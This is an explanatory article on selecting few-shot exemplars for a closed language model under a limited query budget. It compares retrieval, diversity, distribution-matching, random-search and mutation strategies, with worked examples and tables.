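# Choosing few-shot exemplars for a closed language model under a fixed query budget: how the search strategies compare and what they reveal about capability

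## What is being chosen, and what does a query budget count?

In few-shot prompting, a large language model is given a prompt containing a few worked examples of a task, followed by a question to answer. Each example, called an exemplar, pairs an input with its correct output. The exemplars indicate how the model should continue the text, without changing its weights. Researchers also call this "in-context learning", a name that spread with GPT-3, which OpenAI introduced in 2020.

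Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, illustrate the technique with a prompt for judging film reviews:

```
Input: Subpar acting. Sentiment: Negative
Input: Beautiful film. Sentiment: Positive
Input: Amazing. Sentiment:
```

The first two lines are exemplars, the third is the question, and the correct completion is "Positive". The prompt contains no instruction, so only the two exemplars show that the task is to sort reviews by sentiment and that the answer is one of two words.

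A poor prompt can make a capable model look incapable, so the choice of exemplars matters to people who evaluate models. *Prompt Optimization with EASE?* (Wu, Lin and colleagues, 2024) compared ten ways of choosing five exemplars for GPT-3.5 Turbo. On two of its tasks, "sum" and "diff", six of the methods ended with a prompt that scored 0%, and the other four with a prompt that scored 100%. An evaluator who had tried only one of the six would have reported that the model could not do the task. This would have been a failure of elicitation, the effort to make a model show its capability in a test.

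### A closed model and three sets of examples

Many of the strongest models are closed, which limits an evaluator looking for a better prompt to trying one, marking the answers, and trying another. Black-box access is the ability to send text to a model and read its replies. It does not include the model's parameters, its gradients (which would show how a small change in the input changes the output) or the probabilities it assigns to each possible next word (Schneider, Wistuba and colleagues, 2024, *Hyperband-based Bayesian Optimization for Black-box Prompt Selection*). Wan, Sun and colleagues (2024) observed in *Teach Better or Show Smarter?* that Gemini and the most advanced versions of GPT-4 already offered only black-box access in mid-2024.

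Choosing and evaluating exemplars involves three sets of labelled examples. The candidate pool supplies the exemplars. The search scores each candidate prompt on the validation set, and the evaluator uses the held-out test set only to score the final choice. Wan and colleagues used 20% of each task's data for validation and the other 80% for testing.

The pool and the validation set can overlap. Wan and colleagues had no ready-made exemplars, so they had the model answer the validation questions and used its correct answers, along with any reasoning it had written out, as the pool.

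### The objective and the size of the space

The problem has a compact statement. Let E = (e₁, e₂, …, eₖ) be an ordered set of k exemplars from the pool, V the validation set, and f(E, x) the model's reply when the prompt consists of E followed by the question x. Let s be a scoring rule that compares the reply with the correct answer y, for instance 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The average validation score of E is

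F(E) = (1 / |V|) · Σ s( f(E, x), y ), summing over every pair (x, y) in V,

and the task is to find the E for which F(E) is largest. This is the form that Wu and colleagues use. Schneider and colleagues write the same thing with errors instead of scores, and they are careful about two points. What one wants is a prompt that does well on average over all questions of the task, and F is only an estimate of that from the validation questions at hand. And F itself is noisy, since a model may answer the same question differently the second time.

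No formula for F exists outside the model, so the only way to learn F(E) is to run the prompt. Running them all is out of the question. With a pool of 100 examples and k = 5 there are 100 candidates for the first position, 99 for the second, and so on, which makes

100 × 99 × 98 × 97 × 96 = 9,034,502,400

ordered sets. (Wu and colleagues write the size as nᵏ, here ten billion. That count allows an exemplar to appear twice, though their experiments drew exemplars without replacement.) Ignoring order would reduce the number to about 75 million, because any five exemplars have 120 orders. Scoring all nine billion on just 20 questions would mean putting some 180 billion questions to the model. Each search in Wu and colleagues' comparison tried 165 ordered sets; for a pool of 100, that is one in every 55 million.

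### Why the choice and the order matter

Searching among those prompts can be useful because their scores differ, as the first studies of GPT-3 found. In *What Makes Good In-Context Examples for GPT-3?*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2021) drew exemplars at random five times for SST-2, a standard set of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative. Four draws gave accuracies between 93.9% and 95.8%, and the fifth gave 86.9%.

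The order of the exemplars also matters, which is surprising because the order of training examples is usually an afterthought in ordinary machine learning. Zhao and colleagues tested every order of several sets of four SST-2 exemplars and found that reordering alone could move the accuracy of the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 from 54.3%, close to chance, to 93.4%.

They also traced much of the effect to two biases. The model tended to repeat whichever label was most frequent among the exemplars, and to repeat labels that appeared near the end of the prompt. The second bias could outweigh the first. After three positive exemplars and then one negative, the model answered "Negative" nearly 90% of the time.

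These biases mostly shift the model's answers toward one label without reducing its ability to tell the classes apart. For one skewed prompt, Zhao and colleagues found that the model would have been 94% accurate if it had answered "Positive" only when the probability of that word exceeded 68%, instead of the usual 50%. So the model could tell good reviews from bad ones, even though its answers to that prompt didn't show it. They corrected the bias by asking the model for the sentiment of a meaningless input such as "N/A", measuring how far the answer leaned toward one label, and rescaling the probabilities accordingly. This raised average accuracy by up to 30 percentage points. But the correction requires the probabilities, so an evaluator with black-box access has to look for a less biased prompt instead.

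The search for a good exemplar order, at least, has to run on the model under test, because an order that works well on a smaller, cheaper model may not carry over. *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them* (Lu, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) tested all 24 orders of four exemplars on several sizes of GPT-2 and GPT-3. One order scored 88.7% on a GPT-2 model with 1.5 billion parameters but 51.6% on one with 0.8 billion. The rank correlation of the 24 scores between the smaller and the larger GPT-3 was 0.05, so the ranking on one model was almost useless for predicting the ranking on the other.

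Those models are old, and the swings on newer ones are smaller on average. In *Order Matters*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured the effects of exemplar order and selection separately on 14 open models of 0.5 to 27 billion parameters and on GPT-5-nano, a small closed model. They built ten exemplar sets for each task, put each set in ten orders, and scored every combination on 500 questions. Scores had an average standard deviation of 2.0 percentage points when only the order changed, and 2.3 when the set changed under a fixed order rule. Larger models were somewhat steadier, but GPT-5-nano varied more than several much weaker open models, with standard deviations of 2.3 points for order and 2.0 for selection.

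A standard deviation of two points is harmless for many pairs of model and task, but it is an average, and order matters much more for some pairs. When Li and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B sort encyclopedia entries into 14 categories, its accuracy averaged 32.6% over random orders, while the order that did best on a separate validation set reached 63.7% on the test questions. Good orders also did not transfer between tasks. The best order for GSM8K, a set of school math problems, did no better than an average order on the harder problems of MATH.

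*Does Every Instance Count Equally?* (2026) found that when a prompt contains many items to process at once, accuracy under the best and worst arrangements of the items differed by at least 40 percentage points in every model tested, including Gemini 3.1 Pro. The items were not exemplars, and the arrangements placed the labels in deliberate patterns, so the figure does not measure sensitivity to exemplar order, but it does show that position still affects strong models. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025), however, found that for recent strong models on reasoning tasks, eight exemplars often did no better than none and served mainly to set the format of the answer. An evaluator therefore cannot assume that the large effects reported in 2021 are typical, or rule them out for a given model and task without testing.

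### One set for the task, or a new set for each question

Liu and colleagues responded to the instability by building a new prompt for each question. Their method converts every text into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that similar texts lie close together, and uses the pool examples nearest to the question as exemplars. This is per-question selection, whereas task-level selection uses one fixed set of exemplars for every question in the task. On a set of longer film reviews, GPT-3's accuracy was 88.0% with random exemplars, 92.0% with nearest neighbours under a general-purpose embedding, and 93.4% with nearest neighbours under an embedding tuned for sentiment.

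A fixed set still has practical advantages. Wu and colleagues point out that it needs no retrieval at test time and exposes less of the pool to the company that runs the model. *Selecting Demonstrations for Many-Shot In-Context Learning via Gradient Matching* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) adds that it saves computation. When every prompt begins with the same text, the server can process that text once and reuse the result, instead of processing new exemplars for each question, which takes a lot of computation when prompts are long.

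Anyone measuring capability has a stronger reason to prefer a fixed set, because a score under per-question selection can depend a good deal on the retriever. Liu and colleagues left GPT-3 out and let the labels of the retrieved neighbours vote. With the embedding tuned for sentiment, the vote was right 92.5% of the time, less than one point below the full system. With the general-purpose embedding, it was no better than guessing. A fixed set contains the same information for every question, and others can print, rerun and criticise it.

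V, Levi and Anand (2026) argue in *Data Efficient Sample Selection for In-Context Learning* that a fixed set can fail when new questions need skills that none of the exemplars show. Their method, which selects exemplars for each question, gained 8 to 16% over earlier searches that relied on a linear predictor of scores. It also replaced the linear predictor with a more flexible one, so the gain can't be credited to per-question selection alone. They concede that selecting per question takes more work at the time of use.

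### Model calls and prompt evaluations

In task-level selection, the search runs once, before the test, and produces one prompt. A query budget limits that search, and researchers state it in two different units.

A model call is one question sent to the model with one prompt. A prompt evaluation is the scoring of one candidate set of exemplars on the whole validation set, and it takes as many model calls as the set has questions. Wu and colleagues allowed each method 165 prompt evaluations on 20 validation questions:

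165 prompt evaluations × 20 questions = 3,300 model calls.

Wan and colleagues also count prompt evaluations, and stop at 32. Shi, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Prompt Optimization Through the Lens of Best Arm Identification*, count individual calls. They give three reasons for a limit: calls cost money and take time, providers cap daily and monthly use, and for some tasks a human expert has to grade each reply.

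A budget given only in prompt evaluations or only in model calls means little without the size of the validation set. Thirty-two prompt evaluations on 100 questions take 3,200 model calls, almost as many as 165 evaluations on 20 questions, but they cover a fifth as many candidates and score each on five times as many questions. With 20 questions, the score moves in steps of five points, more than twice the typical standard deviation that Li and colleagues measured, so testing more candidates means scoring each one noticeably less precisely.

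The unit also affects which method looks more efficient. Schneider and colleagues call a method sample-efficient if it needs to try few prompts, and query-efficient if it needs few model calls in total. A search that drops a bad prompt after ten questions saves calls, but that saving is hard to record in a count of full prompt evaluations. Model calls are therefore the safer unit for comparing methods that score prompts on different numbers of questions.

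Neither unit fully measures cost. Some methods compute embeddings or query a second language model, and a budget for calls to the model under test doesn't count that work. Calls also differ in price, because providers charge by the length of the text. Wu and colleagues calculated that, at 2024 prices, their 3,300 calls would cost about $27 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and $4,224 for GPT-4 Turbo if the exemplars filled the longest prompt each model accepts.

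## How can exemplars be chosen without testing them on the model?

Some selection rules use none of the query budget. They choose exemplars by comparing the texts in the candidate pool with one another or with the questions. These rules replace the score F(E) with a measure computed from the texts alone, and each measure depends on an assumption about what makes an exemplar helpful.

Contal and McGoldrick (2024), in *RAGSys*, sort the rules for choosing exemplars into those based on relevance to the question, those based on variety among the exemplars, and those that balance the two. Relevance rules came first and are still the usual starting point.

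### Retrieving the nearest examples

The nearest-neighbour method of Liu and colleagues gets its embeddings from a sentence encoder, a small language model separate from the one under test. A common measure of how close two embeddings lie is cosine similarity,

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖),

which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular.

Exemplars can be retrieved by their similarity to the question, on the assumption that similar examples help. Liu and colleagues checked this on 100 items from Natural Questions, a factual question set. GPT-3 answered 46% correctly with the ten nearest examples in the prompt and 31% with the ten farthest. On the full test set, retrieval with their best encoder raised accuracy from 28.6% to 41.6%. The benefit grew with the size of the example pool, since a larger pool is more likely to contain an example close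 to the question, but it also depended on the encoder. On TriviaQA, another factual question set, a general-purpose encoder gave 57.5%, slightly worse than random exemplars at 59.2%, while an encoder trained to compare sentences gave 62.4%.

Two of their cases show that retrieved exemplars can help in different ways. Asked where the Dewey decimal system came from, GPT-3 named a library when given random exemplars. The retrieved exemplars were questions about where the formula for the area of a circle and the name "Jack Russell" came from, and their answers were people. With these, GPT-3 gave the expected answer, Melvil Dewey, so the exemplars had made clear what kind of answer the question called for. In the other case, the question was which city Zeus was the patron god of. GPT-3 said Athens with random exemplars, but gave the expected answer, "Olympia", when a retrieved exemplar mentioned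 the statue of Zeus at Olympia. Here the prompt more or less contained the answer. This difference matters a good deal to someone measuring what the model knows, though hardly to someone who only wants correct answers.

BM25 is an older retrieval rule that matches words and needs no encoder. It adds up a score for each word the example shares with the question. Rare words count more than common ones, each repetition of a word adds less than the last, and a correction keeps long texts from ranking higher just because of their length. *Learning To Retrieve Prompts for In-Context Learning* (Rubin, Herzig and Berant, 2021) compared BM25 with embeddings on three tasks that translate English into a formal notation, such as turning "call Zoey's wife" into a nested command. On MTOP, the dataset this command comes from, the 2.7-billion-parameter open model GPT-Neo scored 7.3% with random exemplars,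 48.7% with embedding retrieval and 52.9% with BM25. BM25 also beat embeddings on the other two tasks.

Rubin and colleagues then trained a retriever on feedback from GPT-Neo. For each training example, they used BM25 to find 50 candidates with similar outputs, put each candidate alone in a prompt, and recorded the probability that GPT-Neo gave to the correct answer. They used the five best candidates as positive cases and the five worst as negative cases to train two encoders, one for questions and one for exemplars, to place each question close to the exemplars that help answer it. This retriever scored 64.2% on MTOP.

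Training the retriever stretches the idea of choosing without testing, because a model must first score candidate exemplars. On the largest task, Rubin and colleagues used 44,000 training examples with 50 candidates for each, which makes 2.2 million scorings. Each scoring needs a probability, which black-box access does not provide. The candidates can instead be scored on a small open model, and the trained retriever can then be used with a large closed one. Rubin and colleagues did this with GPT-Neo in place of GPT-3 and of Codex, a version of GPT-3 trained on code, and found similar gains. Judgements about which examples help thus carried over between models much better than the exemplar orders that Lu and colleagues tested.

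All these retrievers score examples one at a time, although the model reads them together. If the pool contains five near-copies of an example that resembles the question, all five go into the prompt, and four of them add almost nothing. Rubin and colleagues left this dependence between exemplars to later work. Contal and McGoldrick doubt a more basic premise of retrieval, that questions close together in the encoder's space have similar answers. For example, "Is 91 a prime number?" and "Is 97 a prime number?" are nearly the same sentence but have opposite answers.

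### From one question to a whole task

Cosine and BM25 retrieval normally pick the examples closest to a single question, but a fixed set is used for every question. Wu and colleagues therefore adapted both methods to rank each pool example by its average closeness to all the validation questions.

The average hides something. If every embedding is scaled to length 1, cosine similarity is just the dot product, and

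(1 / |V|) · Σ (e · x) = e · m,

where the sum runs over the validation questions x, and m is the mean of their embeddings. The rule therefore reduces the validation set to a single point and picks the examples that lie most nearly in its direction.

Ranking candidate examples by their average similarity to the validation questions can exclude a less common topic from the prompt. Suppose that 12 of 20 validation questions are about algebra and 8 are about geometry, and that two texts have a similarity of 0.9 if they are on the same topic and 0.2 if they are not. An algebra example then has an average similarity of 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62, and a geometry example has 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.48. Every algebra example ranks above every geometry example, so a prompt built from the top of the list contains no geometry.

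Wu and colleagues did not use the top five directly. They kept the ten highest-ranked examples and then tried 165 ordered sets of five from these ten on the model. In this form the text rule only narrows the search, from the nine billion ordered sets in a pool of 100 to

10 × 9 × 8 × 7 × 6 = 30,240.

The trials on the model can find a good order and discard bad combinations, but only among the examples that the ranking kept. Both versions were among the six methods that failed completely on the "sum" and "diff" tasks, where random draws from the whole pool succeeded.

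### Choosing exemplars that differ

Diversity rules are instead meant to keep exemplars from repeating each other. The simplest uses k-means clustering. The algorithm places k centres among the embeddings, assigns each example to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the mean of the examples assigned to it, and repeats the last two steps until the assignments stop changing. The example nearest to each centre then becomes an exemplar. Wan and colleagues used this as their diversity baseline.

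Choosing varied exemplars also offers some protection against wrong ones. In *Automatic Chain of Thought Prompting in Large Language Models* (2022), the model writes the reasoning for the exemplars itself, and some of it is wrong. The mistakes tend to occur among similar questions, so nearest-neighbour retrieval can fill a prompt with several wrong exemplars. If all the mistakes lie in one of eight clusters, taking one example from each cluster selects at most one wrong exemplar. In the paper's experiments, one or two wrong exemplars out of eight did not harm overall performance.

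Clustering embeddings groups texts by meaning, however, and exemplars can also differ in other ways, such as difficulty. *Automatic Prompt Augmentation and Selection with Chain-of-Thought from Labeled Data* (2023) applied k-means to GSM8K, a set of school math problems, and found that most of the chosen exemplars took three or four steps to solve. They covered different subjects but did not include the harder problems. They generally did better than hand-written exemplars, but 2.6 percentage points worse than those chosen by the paper's own method.

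K-means on the pool also doesn't take the test questions into account, so a cluster of irrelevant examples still contributes to the prompt. *Towards Compute-Optimal Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (2025) avoids this by clustering the test questions and choosing the pool examples nearest to the cluster centres. An evaluator who wants to keep the test set unseen could cluster the validation questions instead.

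Another compromise is maximal marginal relevance (MMR), which picks exemplars one at a time. At each step it takes the example with the highest weighted sum of similarity to the question and dissimilarity to the exemplars already picked.

### Determinants as a measure of variety

A determinantal point process, or DPP, scores a whole set at once. It is a probability distribution over sets, which physicists introduced to describe fermions, particles that cannot occupy the same state. To apply it to exemplars, one writes the similarities between the members of a set S in a square table L_S, with ones on the diagonal, and makes the probability of S proportional to the determinant of that table:

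P(S) ∝ det(L_S).

For two exemplars with similarity s, the determinant is 1 × 1 − s × s = 1 − s². A similarity of 0.9 gives 1 − 0.81 = 0.19, and a similarity of 0.1 gives 1 − 0.01 = 0.99. The dissimilar pair is thus about five times as probable as the similar pair, and a pair of identical exemplars has probability zero. *Learning Determinantal Point Processes* (2012) points out that the determinant is the squared volume that the items' vectors span. For two vectors, this volume is the area of the parallelogram they form, which shrinks from a full square to zero as the vectors go from perpendicular to parallel.

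Each exemplar's relevance is represented by a quality score q, and a higher score makes its arrow longer. For two exemplars with similarity s, the determinant becomes q₁² q₂² (1 − s²). If the exemplars within each pair have equal quality, a pair with similarity 0.9 has a larger determinant than a pair with similarity 0.1 once its quality scores are more than about 1.51 times as high. Finding the set with the largest determinant is NP-hard, which makes an exact answer impractical for large pools, so programs usually add one exemplar at a time, choosing the one that increases the determinant most.

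*Compositional Exemplars for In-context Learning* (2023) trained such a process on examples of good and bad sets, and it beat earlier retrievers on 12 benchmarks. The trained process selects a separate set for each question. To choose one fixed set for all questions, Wu and colleagues left the embedding untrained, used cosine similarity for relevance, and averaged the resulting score over the validation questions.

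A variety score rates odd examples highly, even when they are errors. In one of Wu and colleagues' tasks, the model had to infer a variant of pig Latin from the exemplars, and the mislabelled examples repeated the English sentence untranslated. The DPP prompt's score fell from 48.3% with a clean pool to 0% with a tenth of the pool mislabelled. An untranslated sentence probably looks unlike the translated ones around it, which would raise its variety score, though Wu and colleagues did not test this explanation. The cosine version fell only from 65.0% to 63.3%, but it could try 165 ordered sets on the model and drop the bad ones, while the DPP baseline, as they describe it, tested only its highest-scoring set.

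### Matching the validation set as a whole

Exemplars can also be chosen to represent the validation questions, which is a more specific goal than variety. This method treats the exemplars as a small sample and uses the distance between their distribution and that of the validation questions to measure how representative they are. The assumption is that a representative sample will help most.

Maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, does this with average similarities. Let k be a similarity function, also called a kernel. Then

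MMD² = avg k(e, e′) + avg k(x, x′) − 2 · avg k(e, x),

where e and e′ run over the exemplars and x and x′ over the validation questions. A smaller value means a closer match. The first term is high when the exemplars resemble each other, so redundancy counts against a set. The last term lowers the value when the exemplars resemble the questions. The middle term is the same for every candidate set. If the kernel is plain cosine similarity, MMD compares only the mean embedding of the exemplars with the mean embedding of the questions, and it cannot detect a difference in spread. Other kernels can.

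Optimal transport, or OT, compares the two collections item by item. It gives each of the k exemplars a mass of 1/k and each question room for 1/|V|, and looks for the cheapest way to move all the mass from the exemplars to the questions:

OT(S, V) = min Σ πᵢⱼ · (1 − cos(eᵢ, xⱼ)).

Here πᵢⱼ is the mass moved from exemplar i to question j. The mass leaving each exemplar must total 1/k, and the mass reaching each question must total 1/|V|. Each πᵢⱼ is weighted by one minus the cosine similarity between i and j, as in Wu and colleagues' work.

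In the algebra and geometry case there are five exemplars and 20 questions, so each exemplar has to supply four questions. Supplying a question of the same kind costs 1 − 0.9 = 0.1, and one of the other kind 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. Five algebra exemplars supply the 12 algebra questions cheaply and then have to cover the 8 geometry questions at the higher price:

(12 × 0.1 + 8 × 0.8) / 20 = 0.38.

Three algebra exemplars can supply exactly 12 algebra questions, and two geometry exemplars can supply exactly 8 geometry questions, so the cost is 20 × 0.1 / 20 = 0.10, the lowest possible here. The table compares four sets under each rule, with cosine similarity as the kernel for MMD and no quality scores in the determinant.

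| Exemplars | Average similarity (higher is better) | Determinant (higher is better) | MMD² (lower is better) | OT cost (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 algebra | 0.62 | 0.0005 | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| 4 algebra, 1 geometry | 0.59 | 0.0035 | 0.08 | 0.24 |
| 3 algebra, 2 geometry | 0.56 | 0.0051 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| 2 algebra, 3 geometry | 0.54 | 0.0051 | 0.08 | 0.24 |

Average similarity ranks the one-sided set first. The determinant is equally high for the last two sets because it does not depend on how many questions there are of each kind. MMD and OT both rank the set whose mix matches the questions first.

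That mix may not be the best one for the model. The model may already do well on algebra and need all five exemplars for geometry, and we could not tell this from the texts. Five exemplars also cannot represent a task with thirty kinds of question, and 20 validation questions may be a poor sample of the task.

The evidence on these two rules is hard to interpret. Wu and colleagues included both as baselines, and their appendix describes choosing the set with the highest MMD or OT value. Both are distances, so this would pick the exemplars least like the validation questions, unless the code reversed the sign. Elsewhere in the paper, they treat a smaller OT distance as greater relevance, and their own search filters on that basis. Until someone settles this, the baselines' low scores are little evidence for or against matching distributions.

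### Wrong labels, correct labels and order

The rules differ in how much of an example they use. Liu and colleagues embed only the input, so a wrong label does not change how near an example is. Rubin and colleagues also embed the answers of their exemplars, which includes the label in the comparison but does not check whether it is correct.

A correct exemplar can still raise the model's error rate, so checking the labels by hand would not solve the whole problem either. Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, define an exemplar's usefulness as the model's error rate without it minus the error rate with it, so a harmful exemplar has a negative value. They then edited exemplars in ways that kept them correct. They changed "I can say, given my experience, that this film is wonderful" to "I can't say ..." and switched the label from positive to negative. In math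 problems they added irrelevant numbers, such as the weight of some marbles when the question asks only how many there are.

Qiu and colleagues used 32 exemplars on SST-2, the film-review task, and replaced between a quarter and all of them, averaging over 100 random runs. Accuracy fell across model families and sizes, sometimes below the model's score with no exemplars. It fell most for small models and on hard tasks. Qiu and colleagues attribute the drop to a mismatch between the exemplars and the questions, since a model that has seen many negated sentences may start reversing the sentiment of ordinary ones.

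This gives some support to matching exemplars to questions, but the match may have to reflect small differences in wording. "I can say" and "I can't say" share a topic and nearly all their words, so an encoder could easily place them close together, and BM25 would score them almost alike.

Most of these rules cannot determine the order of the exemplars. A determinant, an MMD value or a transport cost is the same for all 120 orders of five exemplars. Retrieval produces a ranking that can serve as an order, but it is unclear whether the nearest example should go first or last. On Natural Questions, Liu and colleagues got 41.6% with the nearest example first and 42.8% with it last, while nearest-first did slightly better on two other question sets. These differences are small next to the 13-point gain from retrieval itself. Where order matters more, as in the sentiment tasks of Zhao and colleagues,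 text-based rules are not enough, and the order has to be chosen at random or by testing on the model.

### What makes a set good: two answers from 2026

Recent work has returned to what the exemplars should provide together. Xin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *UCS*, propose that a good set covers many of the distinct types of example in the pool, including rare ones. They group the pool into clusters and borrow a method that ecologists use to estimate how many species a survey has missed. If f₁ clusters appear once in a set, f₂ appear twice, and so on, the classical Good–Turing estimate of how many new clusters a second sample of the same size would reveal is

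f₁ − f₂ + f₃ − ...

If six clusters appear once and two appear twice in a set of ten exemplars, the set covers eight clusters and the estimate adds 6 − 2 = 4, for a total of 12. If the ten exemplars instead cover five clusters twice each, the estimate is −5, which the method raises to zero, for a total of 5. Xin and colleagues use a smoothed version of the formula and add the weighted total to the score of an existing selection rule.

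On intent-classification tasks, Xin and colleagues got their largest gains, up to 6.2 percentage points, with a rule that picks one fixed set of exemplars for the whole task. Rules that select exemplars for each question gained less. They also report a gain of 12.5 points on a reasoning task about shuffled objects, but that evaluation set had 40 questions, so the gain was five more correct answers. The clusters come from the internal activations of the model under test, which closed models don't expose. An evaluator could use an outside encoder instead, but would lose the match between clusters and model that the method was designed around.

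Li, Chaudhary and Bhaskara (2026), in *Revisiting What Makes a Good Context Subset*, start from the question. Their hypothesis is that a few exemplars should together supply everything the question requires, and they test it by treating the exemplars as building blocks, a "sparse latent basis", from which one should be able to rebuild the question's embedding q:

minimise ‖ q − Σ αᵢ xᵢ ‖, over sets of k exemplars and any weights αᵢ.

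The exact problem is again NP-hard, so they solve it greedily. The procedure picks the exemplar most similar to q, subtracts the part of q that this exemplar accounts for, and then picks the exemplar most similar to the remainder.

Suppose q = (0.8, 0.6) and the pool holds a = (1, 0), its near-copy a′ = (0.99, −0.14), and b = (0, 1). Their similarities to q are 0.8, 0.71 and 0.6, so nearest-neighbour retrieval of two exemplars takes a and a′. The greedy procedure also takes a first, which leaves a remainder of (0, 0.6). Against that remainder, a′ scores −0.08 and b scores 0.6, so the procedure takes b second. It chooses the second exemplar by how well it matches the part of the question that a left out, whereas MMR favours exemplars that differ from a.

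They compared the procedure with random selection, BM25, nearest neighbours and MMR on seven benchmarks and eight open models of about 2 to 8 billion parameters, selecting five exemplars for each question. It beat random selection in 49 of the 56 model-benchmark pairs, and MMR in 34. No rule was best everywhere. On MathQA, where many problems are near-copies of one another with different numbers, BM25 raised accuracy by 11.7 points over a prompt with no exemplars, nearest neighbours by 11.2, and the new procedure by only 4.8. Redundancy seems to do little harm when one close template is enough to solve the problem. On SST-2 the procedure won more often than it lost, but its average gain of 6.1 points was only slightly larger than those of nearest neighbours (6.0) and MMR (5.6).

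On StrategyQA, whose questions require unstated facts, every rule did slightly worse on average than using no exemplars. One question asks whether the ship that recovered Apollo 13 was named after a World War II battle. Nearest-neighbour retrieval found exemplars about Apollo missions and the Moon that contained nothing about ships or battles. To see whether this was typical, Li, Chaudhary and Bhaskara added the answer and its supporting facts to each question and measured how well the chosen exemplars could reconstruct the embedding of the expanded question. Their own procedure scored 0.90 on MathQA and 0.36 on StrategyQA, and the other retrieval rules scored similarly. The wording of a StrategyQA question often doesn't indicate which facts are needed to answer it, so a rule that uses only the wording has little information for choosing useful exemplars.

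## How do random search and evolutionary mutation spend the budget?

Random search and mutation choose exemplars by validation score alone, so they need no embeddings and no theory of what makes an exemplar helpful. Random search draws every candidate set afresh from the whole pool, while mutation makes small changes to the best set found so far.

### Drawing sets at random

With a budget of N prompt evaluations, random search works as follows:

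1. Draw k exemplars from the pool at random, in random order.
2. Score the resulting prompt on the validation set.
3. Repeat until N prompts have scores.
4. Return the prompt with the highest score.

Wu and colleagues, who call random search Best-of-N, used k = 5 and N = 165. Wan and colleagues used k = 3 and N = 32. No draw depends on an earlier score, so all the evaluations can run at the same time.

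A short calculation gives the chance of finding a good set. Call a set good if it belongs to the top fraction q of all ordered sets. One draw misses the good sets with probability 1 − q, and N independent draws all miss with probability (1 − q)ᴺ. The chance that at least one draw is good is therefore

P = 1 − (1 − q)ᴺ.

*Random Search for Hyper-Parameter Optimization* (Bergstra and Bengio, 2012) used the same formula for tuning the settings of machine-learning models, with a target that covered 1% of the space.

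| Prompt evaluations | Top 5% | Top 1% | Top 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 34% | 8% | 0.8% |
| 32 | 81% | 28% | 3% |
| 165 | over 99.9% | 81% | 15% |

The formula does not depend on the size of the space. The top 1% of nine billion ordered sets contains 90 million sets, and 165 random draws are as likely to hit one of them as to hit one of the best 100 in a space of 10,000. This is why random search can do well after trying a tiny share of the possible prompts.

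However, the formula only concerns ranks, and a highly ranked set may score only slightly above average. If scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of two points, close to the averages that Li and colleagues measured, the top 5% begins 3.3 points above the mean, the top 1% at 4.7 points and the top 0.1% at 6.2. Reaching these levels with 95% probability takes 59, 299 and 2,995 draws respectively, so each further point requires many more evaluations than the last. If only one set in 100,000 makes the model succeed at all, 165 draws will almost certainly miss it.

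The calculation also assumes scoring without noise. With noise, a mediocre set can outscore a good one by luck, so the search may draw a good set and fail to select it.

Bergstra and Bengio tuned a type of neural network with up to 32 settings on eight datasets. They compared 128 random trials with an earlier search that had combined grids with human judgement and used 41 trials on average. Random search found a better model on one dataset, an equally good one on four and a worse one on three. They concluded that the best settings lay in small regions that random trials did not find reliably. They still recommended random search as the natural baseline for any method that learns from earlier trials.

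### Random search in DSPy and promptolution

The best-known implementation for exemplars is in DSPy, an open-source framework for building programs out of language-model calls. DSPy's guide *BootstrapFewShot family* describes how it creates exemplars by "bootstrapping". Like Wan and colleagues, DSPy turns correct model answers into exemplars. A teacher, by default a copy of the program itself, answers the training questions. Before asking the teacher a question, DSPy removes that question from the teacher's exemplars so the teacher cannot copy the answer.

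By default the search builds 16 random candidates. For each one it shuffles the training set, bootstraps between one and four exemplars, and adds ordinary labelled examples to bring the total to as many as 16. It also scores three fixed candidates: a prompt with no exemplars, one with labelled examples only, and one with exemplars bootstrapped from the unshuffled training set. That makes 19 evaluations, unless the search reaches a target score set by the user and stops early.

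Bootstrapping uses model calls that a count of prompt evaluations leaves out. If the teacher gets a quarter of the questions right, collecting four exemplars takes about 16 attempts. If it gets none right, it collects nothing, and the usual remedy is a stronger teacher. *Optimizing Instructions and Demonstrations for Multi-Stage Language Model Programs* (2024) used a stronger teacher on two difficult tasks, with GPT-4o producing exemplars for the much smaller Llama-3-8B. An evaluator should report this choice, because the prompt then contains a stronger model's work. The same experiments allowed 20 to 50 full evaluations on 500 questions, or 10,000 to 25,000 program runs, each making one to four model calls.

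If the user supplies no validation set, DSPy by default scores candidates on the training set, which is also the source of the exemplars. (A comment in the source code marks this choice as something to fix.) With 50 training questions and 16 exemplars, the prompt contains the answers to almost a third of the questions used for scoring, which biases the comparison against the candidate without exemplars.

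*promptolution* (Zehle, Heiß and colleagues, 2025) presents a library that uses random search to add exemplars to a finished instruction. The library also offers random selection, which draws one set without comparing it with others. For the main optimisers, users can set the budget in tokens, the units of text by which providers charge.

### Mutating the best set so far

Mutation borrows from evolution the idea of keeping what works and varying it slightly. In its simplest form it has four steps:

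1. Score a random set, which becomes the current best.
2. Replace one of its exemplars with another from the pool, chosen at random.
3. Score the new set, and make it the current best if its score is higher.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the budget runs out.

Wu and colleagues' version, Evo, makes one mutation at a time. With five exemplars chosen from a pool of 100, the current best set differs by a single swap from 475 others (5 × 95).

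Here is an invented run with a pool of ten examples (A to J), three exemplars per prompt, 20 validation questions and a budget of eight prompt evaluations.

| Evaluation | Change | Set scored | Score | Current best afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | random start | B F H | 50% | B F H |
| 2 | F → C | B C H | 45% | B F H |
| 3 | H → D | B F D | 65% | B F D |
| 4 | B → J | J F D | 55% | B F D |
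| 5 | F → A | B A D | 70% | B A D |
| 6 | D → G | B A G | 50% | B A D |
| 7 | A → E | B E D | 60% | B A D |
| 8 | B → I | I A D | 80% | I A D |

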